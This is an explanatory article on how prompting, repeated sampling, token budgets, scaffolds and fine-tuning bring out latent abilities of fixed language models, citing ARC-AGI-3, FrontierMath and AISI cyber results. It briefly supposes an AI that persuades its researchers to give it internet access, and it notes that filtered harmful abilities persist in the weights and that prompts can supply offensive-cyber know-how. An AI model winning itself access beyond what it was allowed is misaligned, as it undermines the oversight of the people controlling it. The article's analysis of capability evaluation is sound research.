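# How scaffolds, tools, prompting and fine-tuning reveal latent capabilities of language models after release

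## What it means for a capability to be latent

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Training fixes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it outputs for a given input. With the same weights, the model can do well or badly at a task, depending on the instructions in the input, the software around the model and how much computation each answer gets. A latent capability is one that the existing weights support but the current setup does not bring out.

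GPT-5.6 Sol is a recent case. OpenAI introduced the model in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, and twenty days later published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. The official test program discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work the game out afresh at each move from a partial list of past moves and some brief notes. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old material instead of deleting it. With no change to the model's weights, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The score compares the number of actions taken with a human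 baseline, and OpenAI puts the average human tester at 48 percent.

OpenAI ran this comparison on its own product and has an interest in the higher figure. The 7.8 percent on the official leaderboard comes from a different set of games, so comparing it with the 38.3 percent would overstate the effect. The better measurement came after release, but ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, already retained reasoning and summarized long histories, so the earlier public score was for a weaker system than the one customers were using.

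### The parts of an AI system

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with a single function, fixed by its weights and architecture. The function takes a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. A separate program cuts the text into tokens beforehand, so strictly speaking the model does not take in text. Another program turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token, which is added to the list before the process repeats. The prompt is the whole input, which can include the user's question, standing instructions from the developer, worked examples, and pages of documentation that the user never sees.

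Even a plain chat needs some software around the model. A scaffold is a more extensive version of that software. It feeds the model its inputs, runs its tool calls, manages its memory and determines when the model stops. Many developers say "harness" instead, and usage is loose enough that Hugging Face published a glossary to clarify it, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the two words as synonyms but reserves "evaluation harness" for the separate system that runs and grades tests.

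A tool is a function that the model can call through the scaffold, such as a browser or a calculator. For a calculator, the developer writes a prompt that describes the tool and the format for requesting a calculation. When the model outputs tokens in that format, the scaffold recognizes the request, runs the calculator and pastes the answer into the prompt, and the model continues from there. The model itself only outputs tokens throughout this process. An AI system consists of the model and its prompts, scaffold, tools and stored data.

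Unlike all of these, fine-tuning changes the model's weights by continuing its training on a further, usually much smaller, set of examples. Harding and Sharadin therefore count the result as a second model. Post-training enhancement means any technique, including fine-tuning, that improves a trained model's results at low cost compared with retraining. Elicitation is the attempt to get a model's best possible performance on a task, and the elicitation gap is the difference between measured performance and what plausible further elicitation would achieve.

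### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

People want to know what a model "can" do even when it is a file on a disk, doing nothing. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, Apollo Research, November 2023) uses affordances to separate several senses of "can". An affordance is a resource or opportunity in the environment through which a system can affect the world, such as internet access or a robot arm.

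A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances, whether or not it could ever get them. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do with the affordances it has now. Its reachable capabilities are those plus whatever it could do with further affordances it could eventually obtain.

Conversation is an absolute capability of a chatbot in cold storage, but it is neither contextual nor reachable until somebody loads the model and runs it. In the paper's other main example, GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers, which puts the sum outside its contextual capabilities, but with a browser it could navigate to a calculator page, which makes the sum reachable. This example dates from 2023 and is no guide to the arithmetic of current models. Sharkey and colleagues also imagine a dangerous system whose only affordance is a text terminal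 to its researchers. If it can persuade them to grant it internet access, its contextual capabilities are small but its reachable ones are large.

Taken literally, the definition of absolute capability is too broad. For almost any task, we can imagine an affordance that would do the task for the system, so a system that can press a button would count as absolutely capable of whatever the machinery behind the button does.

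Scaffolding causes a second difficulty, because Sharkey and colleagues classify it in two ways. They count scaffolding prompts among the system's own parameters, so a new prompt changes the system's absolute capabilities even though the weights stay constant. They also list scaffolding among the affordances, and by their definitions a change of affordances leaves absolute capabilities unchanged. They reconcile the two by saying that scaffolding programs influence affordances while scaffolding prompts shape capabilities. This distinction is coherent, but a typical upgrade changes both at once (a loop that calls the model several times, with a new prompt for each call), which makes it hard to say whether the absolute capabilities grew. It is simpler to hold the weights fixed and treat everything else as changeable, including prompts, programs, tools, databases and permissions. From here on,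 "latent" means latent relative to the weights.

### When a model has an ability

Whether an ability is latent depends on what counts as having an ability, and a single success or failure is poor evidence of that. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any given correct answer, but nobody would say it knows the answer. Failures can also mislead, because cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, the expression of that capacity on some occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she does not understand the wording. A base model (one without further training as an assistant) may fail the same sort of test because it cannot answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns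 to the alternative answers show the competence. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) adds that computational limits and interference within the network's own mechanisms can also reduce performance.

Harding and Sharadin reject the obvious fix, which is to credit a model with an ability if it reliably succeeds under some conditions, because reliable success can be a coincidence. They suspect that most practitioners work with this idea. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without doing any addition. Real evaluations have the same problem when a model has memorized the test data or exploits a shallow pattern in the questions.

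Their own analysis adds a conditional. A model M can do a task φ if and only if there is some set of background conditions B under which the following holds reliably across test questions: if the best explanation of M's output is that the output aims at φ, then M succeeds at φ. They say that a model whose output is best explained this way "tries", without committing to the view that it has intentions. They also offer a behavioural test for trying. If the question is 23 + 34, the output should change when 23 is replaced with 24, but stay the same when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question fails the first part of the test. An evaluator discards the answers that were not attempts, measures the success rate among the rest, and repeats this under other prompts and sampling settings, because reliable success under one set of conditions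 is enough to show that the model can do the task.

That "some" leaves room for latent abilities, but it also makes them hard to rule out. Reliable success under one unusual prompt is enough to show that a model has an ability. If forty prompts fail, evaluators have some evidence that the model lacks the ability, but they have not shown that a forty-first would fail. Sharkey and colleagues likewise say that behavioural tests can show that a behaviour is among a system's absolute capabilities, but cannot conclusively show that it is not. They look to interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, for stronger evidence of absence, though in 2023 they judged its methods inadequate for this.

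### Does the ability belong to the model or to the whole system?

A model may succeed at a task only inside an elaborate scaffold. Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, a team at Duke University built a harness in which a reasoning model could write and run Python code to search the record of its own past moves. Symbolica AI built another, in which a top-level orchestrator never interacted with the game directly and delegated to subagents that returned short summaries. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that each harness solved all three environments that were public at the time.

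Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, the scaffold is one of the background conditions, and since suitable conditions exist, the model has the ability. But they also regard the boundary of a model as largely a matter of convention, and suggest that one may sensibly treat whatever evaluators hold fixed across all evaluations of a model as part of it. When a scaffold chains model calls together in complex ways, they think it is appropriate to view the scaffold as a change to the architecture, which creates a new model. One can therefore use their framework to attribute Symbolica's result either to the underlying network or to a new model made up of the network and scaffold combined.

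Practitioners also disagree about what to evaluate. Anthropic holds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model working together. ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, wanted a score for the model. The Decoder reported that it responded to OpenAI's July result by saying that official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. By September, ARC Prize was publishing both kinds of score. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, at its maximum reasoning setting, scores 62.7 percent in a standard harness, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 98.6 percent in a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning and summarizes long histories.

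A convention for calling a capability latent need not be arbitrary, because it can be based on which part of the system does the work. OpenAI's two settings preserved or condensed what was already in GPT-5.6 Sol's context and added no new knowledge of the games, so the improvement is attributable to the weights. In the Duke harness, an interpreter executes the code, but the model writes it. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra writing its own maze solver under comparable conditions and described the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. With the calculator page, someone else's program does the addition, and the model contributes only the knowledge of where to go and what to type.

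Some scaffolds contain much of the solution to one particular task. A secondary report by Noqta describes an ARC Prize test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness engineered for specific public games, scored 97.1 percent on one game and 0 percent on another. If the report is accurate, much of the first result came from whoever wrote the harness. An evaluator could adapt Harding and Sharadin's perturbation test to check such cases by keeping the scaffold and either changing the task or swapping in a much weaker model. If the success disappears on the new task or persists with the weaker model, the scaffold is probably its source.

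A model can also have an ability that the system containing it lacks. Harding and Sharadin hold that if a content filter blocks every harmful output, the system lacks the harmful ability but the model retains it in a "masked" form. Anyone who obtains the weights without the filter also obtains the ability.

### Uncovering an ability and adding one

Retaining the reasoning in OpenAI's test revealed an ability the model already had, whereas a calculator adds an ability if the model could not do the sums unaided. Prompts can add abilities too. Sharkey and colleagues describe a system prompt that contains documentation for cyber-offence software, with which the system may show offensive skills that the model alone did not have. The model can already read a manual and apply it, but the prompt supplies the manual's contents.

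Fine-tuning is harder to classify, because it may do either and the scores before and after can look the same. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to count how much usable information the training writes into the weights. Go through the training examples in order. Before the model trains on an example, record its loss, which is the length of the code needed to transmit the right answer using the model's own predictions. Subtract the average loss of the finished model on fresh examples, and add up the differences:

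$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the loss on example $i$ under the weights just before training on it, $\theta^*$ is the final weights, and $n$ is the number of examples. The sum measures the predictive structure that training extracted and that carries over to new cases. Random labels contain no such structure, so they give a value near zero. If the model already had an ability, a few examples should bring the loss down to its final level, and the total should stay small relative to the improvement from training. The paper supports these claims with proofs and toy models, and leaves measurements to a companion paper.

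Harding and Sharadin offer a rougher rule, which is that if a model can learn a task with very little computation relative to its original training, this is indirect evidence that it already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of computation needed could measure how hard an ability is to elicit. Whether an ability is latent or new matters in practice because, as Donoway and colleagues note, people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, whereas teaching a new one requires more information.

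### Measured, represented and actual options

An agent's own picture of its options can differ both from what evaluators measured and from what the system could do. A world model is an agent's internal representation of its situation and of what its actions would cause. A represented option is a course of action whose availability and results enter into the agent's own predictions or value estimates. GPT-6 Astra's game notes are an unusually readable example. ARC Prize found in them a home-made shorthand for objects, coordinates and rules, with plans written as ordered sequences of moves. Each of these sequences is a represented option. A winning sequence missing from the notes may still be available to the system, or the network may represent it somewhere that the notes do not show.

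The invented cases below use the six-digit sum to show where people might disagree. They assume a model that cannot do the sum unaided.

| Setup | What evaluators measured | What the system represents | What is in fact open to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested without a browser; deployed with one that the prompt describes | Failure | A route through a calculator page | The route works |
| Tested without a browser; deployed with one that the prompt omits | Failure | No such route | The route works, if the model happens to output a valid request |
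| Tested with a browser; deployed with the connection blocked | Success | A route through a calculator page | No route |

OpenAI's July comparison is a milder case. The games allowed the same moves under both harnesses, but the harnesses differed in how much of the model's earlier reasoning about the rules was in its context when it chose a move. This presumably affected which longer plans its predictions covered. OpenAI reports that the model followed more coherent strategies when it could use its earlier reasoning.

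Harding and Sharadin discuss which actions are "practically available" to a text-only model. They suggest that an action is available to the degree that the model assigns probability to outputs that would carry it out. This is close to a measure of what the model represents, but the two can differ. A model trained to refuse may still predict accurately what some action would do, yet almost never take it. A model may also output a working command without predicting what the command will cause, and a safety rule that relies on the model's own estimates would then have no estimate to use.

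## How prompts and extra computation improve a fixed model's results

People who cannot change a model's weights can still change its prompts and pay for more output. Neither requires the developer's help, so users can keep finding improvements for as long as the model is available.

### Few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting

A few-shot prompt gives a few example questions with their answers, then the question the user wants answered. A model that continues text tends to continue the pattern, so it produces an answer of the same kind. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, only the question and perhaps an instruction.

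Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the few-shot format but added reasoning steps to the sample answers. In their illustration, a standard prompt contains a question about tennis balls and only the final answer, 11. The model is then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, and it wrongly answers 27. In the chain-of-thought version, the sample answer shows the steps: Roger started with 5 balls, two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same eight for four of their five sets of arithmetic problems.

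A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write out its reasoning. They then gave the model a second prompt with the question, the reasoning and a phrase such as "The answer is" for it to complete.

The table gives accuracy in percent. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and MultiArith contains simpler problems that still take several steps. PaLM and LaMDA are Google models, and text-davinci-002 is a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

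| Source and method | Model | Test | Without steps | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, few-shot | PaLM, 540 billion weights | GSM8K | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Wei and colleagues, few-shot | text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| Wei and colleagues, few-shot | LaMDA, 137 billion weights | GSM8K | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| Wei and colleagues, few-shot | LaMDA, 8 billion weights | GSM8K | 3.2 | 1.6 |
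| Kojima and colleagues, zero-shot | text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| Kojima and colleagues, zero-shot | text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| Kojima and colleagues, zero-shot | PaLM, 540 billion weights | GSM8K | 12.5 | 43.0 |

Examples without reasoning steps helped much less. On MultiArith, two such examples raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 17.7 to 33.7 percent, and eight raised it only to 33.8 percent.

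The original GPT-3 is the clearest case of a gain after release. OpenAI published it in 2020, and in May 2022 Kojima and colleagues found that their sentence sharply raised the scores of its largest version too. (Other researchers had tried a similar sentence in 2021 but had not measured its effect across tasks.) The delay was shorter for the models in the table. OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on data up to June 2021, so it is newer than the original GPT-3. Google announced PaLM in April 2022, after Wei and colleagues had first posted their paper, so the PaLM scores come from a revision of that paper.

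The exact wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen sentences on MultiArith. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5 percent, 21 points less than "Let's think step by step", and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5 percent, slightly worse than adding nothing. Wei and colleagues report a more extreme case from preliminary experiments on reversing a list of five items. Two of them could not write a chain-of-thought prompt that worked despite their best efforts, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. If only the first two had tried, they would reasonably have concluded that the model could not reverse lists.

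A badly chosen baseline can also exaggerate the effect of a prompt. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the step-by-step sentence appeared to raise accuracy from 12.7 to 54.8 percent. But 12.7 percent is far below chance, which suggests that the model was not answering in the required form. When Kojima and colleagues ended the baseline prompt with "The answer is", the model scored 54.3 percent without reasoning, and the step-by-step version scored 52.3 percent.

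### Why written-out steps help

A language model passes its input through the same number of layers for each token it produces, however hard the question is. When each step of a problem depends on the result of the previous one, the problem can require more steps than those layers can perform in sequence. If the model writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input, and the next pass can start from it. A long written solution therefore allows a much longer sequence of computations than a single answer token does. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) cites a 2024 theoretical analysis concluding that transformers (the standard architecture for language models) with a constant number of layers need a chain of thought to solve inherently sequential problems.

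Wei and colleagues tested two other explanations for why writing out reasoning steps helps. The first is that extra tokens of any kind help because they give the model more computation. To test this, they prompted the 137-billion-weight LaMDA to output a row of dots before answering, with as many dots as there were characters in the equation it needed. It scored 6.4 percent on GSM8K, compared with 6.5 percent without the dots and 14.3 percent with real reasoning steps. The second explanation is that the reasoning only reminds the model of relevant knowledge. When they had the model write its reasoning after the answer, it scored 6.1 percent. Both results fit the sequential account, in which the model uses earlier steps to work out later ones, because dots carry no intermediate results forward and steps written after the answer can't affect it.

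The written steps also have to be good enough to build on. In 2022, models with fewer than about 100 billion weights wrote fluent but illogical chains of reasoning, and their scores often fell, as the smaller LaMDA's did. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that the necessary size has been shrinking as developers fine-tune models to reason in steps, and that a model orders of magnitude smaller can learn to do this by training on a large model's reasoning.

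### Prompting models that already reason

Developers now train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps without being asked, so telling them to think step by step helps less. Even for models without this training, the instruction helped on fewer kinds of tasks than early results suggested. Sprague et al. (2025), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, found that chain of thought helps mainly on mathematical and symbolic problems. Much of that improvement came from carrying out symbolic steps more accurately, which a dedicated symbolic solver did better than the model. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025) examines tasks on which people do worse when they think deliberately, and identifies some where chain of thought also lowers a model's performance.

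There is less evidence on reasoning models. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, cites a finding that chain-of-thought prompts significantly lowered reasoning models' results on various cognitive psychology tasks. In one example from the guide, ChatGPT-5 was asked to count references. It reasoned for under five seconds in one conversation and got the number wrong, but in a new conversation it reasoned for about 400 seconds and got it right. The guide also reports more consistent results when the prompt told models to think hard than when they set their own effort. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that prompts for reasoning models may now work largely by changing how much computation the models use.

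Other parts of a prompt still matter, and people no longer have to write them by trial and error. Kojima and colleagues left open how to create better templates automatically, and *GEPA* (2025) introduces a program that does this. It runs an AI system on sample tasks, collects the reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs, and diagnoses in ordinary language what went wrong. It then rewrites the prompt, tests the new version, and combines lessons from earlier versions that did well in different respects. According to its developers, GEPA beat MIPROv2, the leading earlier prompt optimizer, by over 10 percent, with a 12 percent gain in accuracy on the 2025 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition. It also scored higher than a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights and had used 24,000 trial runs. Anyone who can run a released model and score its attempts can repeat this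 search for every new task.

### Repeated sampling

Because the choice of each token is normally random, the same prompt can lead to a wrong answer one time and a right one the next. Suppose that each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

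For $p = 0.05$ and $k = 50$, the chance that every attempt fails is $0.95^{50}$, or about 0.08, so the chance of at least one success is about 92 percent. Fourteen attempts are enough to make success more likely than not. An evaluator who allowed only one attempt would see the model fail 19 times out of 20.

The standard historical measurements come from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*. They call the share of problems that at least one attempt solves "coverage", a quantity that programmers also know as pass@k. To estimate it, they generated $N$ answers to each problem, counted the correct ones, $C$, and calculated how often a random selection of $k$ answers would include a correct one:

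$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections that contain only wrong answers. Averaging over the problems gives the coverage for the whole test.

SWE-bench Lite asks models to fix real bugs from software projects on GitHub. In tests by Brown and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of the issues with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt result from any system at the time was 43 percent. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with OpenAI's more expensive GPT-4o, using the same scaffold, solved 24 percent for $39. All the models the researchers sampled repeatedly already had public weights, so these gains came after release.

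Coverage often rose smoothly as the number of samples increased over several orders of magnitude. Brown and colleagues fitted it with the curve $c \approx \exp(ak^b)$, where $c$ is coverage, $k$ is the number of samples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and task. The fit was imperfect, especially on one set of formal mathematics problems.

Repeated sampling doesn't help a model whose chance of success on each attempt is practically zero. None of the Pythia models, a family of small research models with up to 12 billion weights, solved a single competitive programming problem in 10,000 attempts. On the MATH benchmark, however, the version with 160 million weights solved 0.27 percent of the problems with one attempt and 57 percent with 10,000. A problem counted as solved if any attempt ended in the correct final answer, and because the answers are short, some of this success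 was presumably luck.

### Recognizing the right answer

Generating fifty answers, of which one or two are correct, helps only if there is a way to identify the correct ones. Tests can check every candidate program, and a proof checker can verify every line of a formal proof, so in these domains higher coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples) leads directly to more solved problems. Most other questions have no such automatic check, so someone has to choose among the answers.

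Majority voting is a common way to choose among many sampled answers. It takes the most frequent one, which works well if the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one. Kojima and colleagues report that voting raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 43.0 to 70.1 percent when the prompt included the step-by-step sentence. But if the correct answer appears in 5 percent of samples and one wrong answer appears in 20 percent, fifty samples will probably include the correct answer, yet a vote will usually select the wrong one. Taking more samples makes that mistake more likely.

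Brown and colleagues observed this limit with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH. As the number of samples per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent, but the best result from voting or from reward models (networks trained to score answers) rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. With 10,000 samples, more than half of the problems had a correct answer among the samples that none of these methods picked out.

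Newer systems still have trouble selecting the correct solution from several attempts. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models on a broad mix of agent tasks and found that parallel attempts helped less than they could have, because the models did not reliably choose a correct solution when they had generated one. But where selection is easy, sampling can compete with long reasoning. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) used a prompt to make reasoning models skip their written reasoning. As the number of attempts grew, their coverage matched or exceeded that of the same models with reasoning, and they used far fewer tokens.

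### Attempts that fail together

The formula above needs a success probability for each problem. Using the average over a whole test gives an upper bound on coverage, which can be far too high. For example, a model might solve 5 percent of a test's problems with one attempt each. If every problem has a 5 percent chance of being solved, fifty attempts at each will solve about 92 percent of them. If the model always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the rest, fifty attempts will still solve 5 percent. Real tests lie somewhere between these cases. Attempts can also fail for a shared reason, such as a missing tool or a misleading phrase in the prompt, and then a different prompt may achieve more than another fifty samples.

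A small example comes from *FrontierMath Tier 4* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. It reports two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 48 very difficult mathematics problems. The model solved six problems in each run, four of them both times, for a total of eight different problems.

Epoch AI has since produced a more demanding test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave models 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularized, all still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them for interest and difficulty, and included only conjectures whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a program can check the whole proof, so a correct answer is easy to recognize. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release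 version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with the same version of Astra, many of them with larger budgets or a different agent setup. Counting every attempt, including the original run, it resolved five conjectures:

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
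|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The model completed two to five attempts at each of another 56 conjectures, 172 in total, and none succeeded. Across all the conjectures, about 7 percent of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same 7 percent chance, the probability of six successes in six attempts at a given problem would be less than one in a million. The model could evidently solve two of the problems almost every time, had an uncertain chance on three more, and had a low or zero chance on most of the others.

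For any one of those 56 problems, the failures prove little, because three attempts with a 5 percent chance of success each would all fail 86 percent of the time. But the problems cannot all have had a chance that high, because 172 attempts at 5 percent would almost certainly have produced at least one success. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Budgets, setups and numbers of attempts all varied, so nobody can separate the benefit of trying again from the benefit of spending more on each attempt.

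A pricing error gives partial evidence of whether a larger budget helps. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the test program charged for its tokens at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, about half the true price. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran on to between $545 and $572. With the extra money, Astra disproved problem 1 at a cost of $405, a result that Adamczewski and Bloom removed from the official score. On problem 548, it spent the whole enlarged budget and failed. A separate attempt later succeeded for $363, so luck or the changed setup made the difference there, rather than the extra money. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their correction is flawed, because the model could see the incorrect figure for its remaining budget and might have worked differently had it seen the true one.

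Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release that month of more than 700 proofs. Those solutions did not come from this version of Astra under a known budget, so they don't measure what its weights could do.

### Token and money budgets

Long attempts matter even more for agents, which work through many rounds of actions. Evaluators usually cap the tokens, time or money an agent may use, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much those caps affect results. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the institute and the security company Irregular reran private hacking tests on models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and condensed older history to fit the model's context. Models solved about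 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the token budget, so each further gain of the same size took twice as many extra tokens as the last. A run at the 50-million-token limit still cost only about $10 on average and never as much as $60. Newer models made better use of larger budgets than older ones. However, AISI could not determine exactly how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the scaffold, and its samples were too small for precise success rates.

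In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the effect as a time horizon, the length of task (in time a skilled person would need) at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. At the frontier, the horizon on hacking tasks was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because AISI had earlier said that the longest task in this set was 12 hours. The larger budget also made progress appear faster, with a trend about 60 percent steeper for models released over the previous year.

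AISI's explanation is that tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. In its data and in a set of software tasks, work that takes a person a minute needed thousands of tokens, and an hour's work needed millions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

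The effect extends to some tasks outside hacking, but not all. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on two software benchmarks by about 25 percent, whereas every model levelled off within its usual budget on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. AISI suggests that additional computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. The benefit also varies within security work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on the offensive benchmark Cybench rose with spending. On a defensive benchmark, where agents investigate attacks from records, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at relatively low cost, and more expensive runs did not necessarily do better.

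An agent's ability to make use of a long run determines whether a large budget is better spent on one long attempt or many short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared the two approaches for four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It scored solutions on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. Independent sampling gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because the best solution in a pool is ten times as likely to come from a group of samples ten times as large. All four agents kept improving across the whole range, but by the largest budgets each was gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase. Starting afresh would then have improved the results more than continuing, provided that someone could pick out the best solution.

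Irregular proposes to judge such spending by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high at small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. For the Erdős problems, Adamczewski and Bloom estimate an expected cost of about $10,000 per solution, based on $300 per attempt and a 3 percent success rate. Someone who could have chosen problem 74 in advance would have paid between $47 and $271.

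## How tools and scaffolds extend a fixed model

A language model only produces text, even with better prompts and more computation. To fix a bug or play a game, it needs a scaffold that acts on its output and calls it again with the result.

### One pass through the agent loop

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a deliberately simple coding agent, with one tool that runs shell commands and another that views and edits files. Suppose the agent has to fix a real bug in Django, a Python web framework, whose login function queries the database even when the username is missing.

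The scaffold builds a prompt with the bug report, the location of the code, instructions for running the project's tests and descriptions of the two tools. The model outputs a request to search for the login function. The scaffold recognizes the request, runs the search and adds the results to the prompt. The model then requests an edit that makes the function return immediately if there is no username, and after that it requests a test run. If a test fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the prompt and the model tries again. When the prompt grows too long for the model's context, the scaffold shortens it. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools or hits a limit on time, tokens or money.

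Each part of this loop removes one kind of failure and can cause another. Without tool descriptions in the prompt, the model would have no information about which tools it can call. But a prompt can also give too much direction. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that Johan Land, an independent researcher, built for ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Land tried prompts that told the models to identify objects before describing the transformation, and prompts that suggested looking for symmetry or rotation. The more detailed the instructions, the worse the system did on the hardest puzzles. Land thinks that the models focused on following the template instead of on solving the puzzle, and that their attempts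 became too similar. He observed this during development, not in controlled experiments.

A scaffold can only run requests it can parse, so many developers force the model's output into a strict format such as JSON. This prevents malformed commands, but Land found that it lowered accuracy on his puzzles, so he let the models answer freely and wrote a more tolerant parser. Input format also affected performance. Comma-separated values worked best of nine ways to write a grid as text, and poor choices lowered performance by roughly 10 percent.

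Running a model's requests gives the model feedback. Land's system had models write programs to solve the puzzles, either in a single response or by running drafts in a sandbox (an isolated environment), looking at the output and revising the code. The single-response version was much cheaper and sometimes solved puzzles that nothing else did, but it was less reliable when a program needed debugging. Feedback that covers too little can mislead the model, because a program can reproduce every example grid and still apply the wrong rule to the new one.

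The scaffold also manages memory, because the model has only its prompt to work from on each call. A scaffold can delete the oldest messages, replace them with a summary (OpenAI calls this compaction) or have the model write notes to carry forward. In OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, keeping the private reasoning and summarizing old material instead of deleting it nearly tripled the score. Deletion also keeps the context nearly full for much of a long task, which according to OpenAI can slightly impair the model's performance. To retain the reasoning, a developer using OpenAI's newer programming interface only needs to pass along the identifier of the previous response. An agent that remembers more can also carry out longer plans, so memory affects how much it can influence later events.

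A summary may omit a detail that later matters, and retained reasoning can lead a model to persist with a wrong theory. Land abandoned a design in which one model call wrote hints for the next, because the hints narrowed the range of ideas.

Some scaffolds add a separate check on the model's work. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which several agents work together on a mathematical problem. An agent that writes code cannot mark it as finished until the tests pass and a reviewer agent accepts both the code and the answers the tests expect. Every reviewer must approve a written report. On one combinatorics problem, reviewers caught several logical errors of the kind that simpler systems had made on the same problem.

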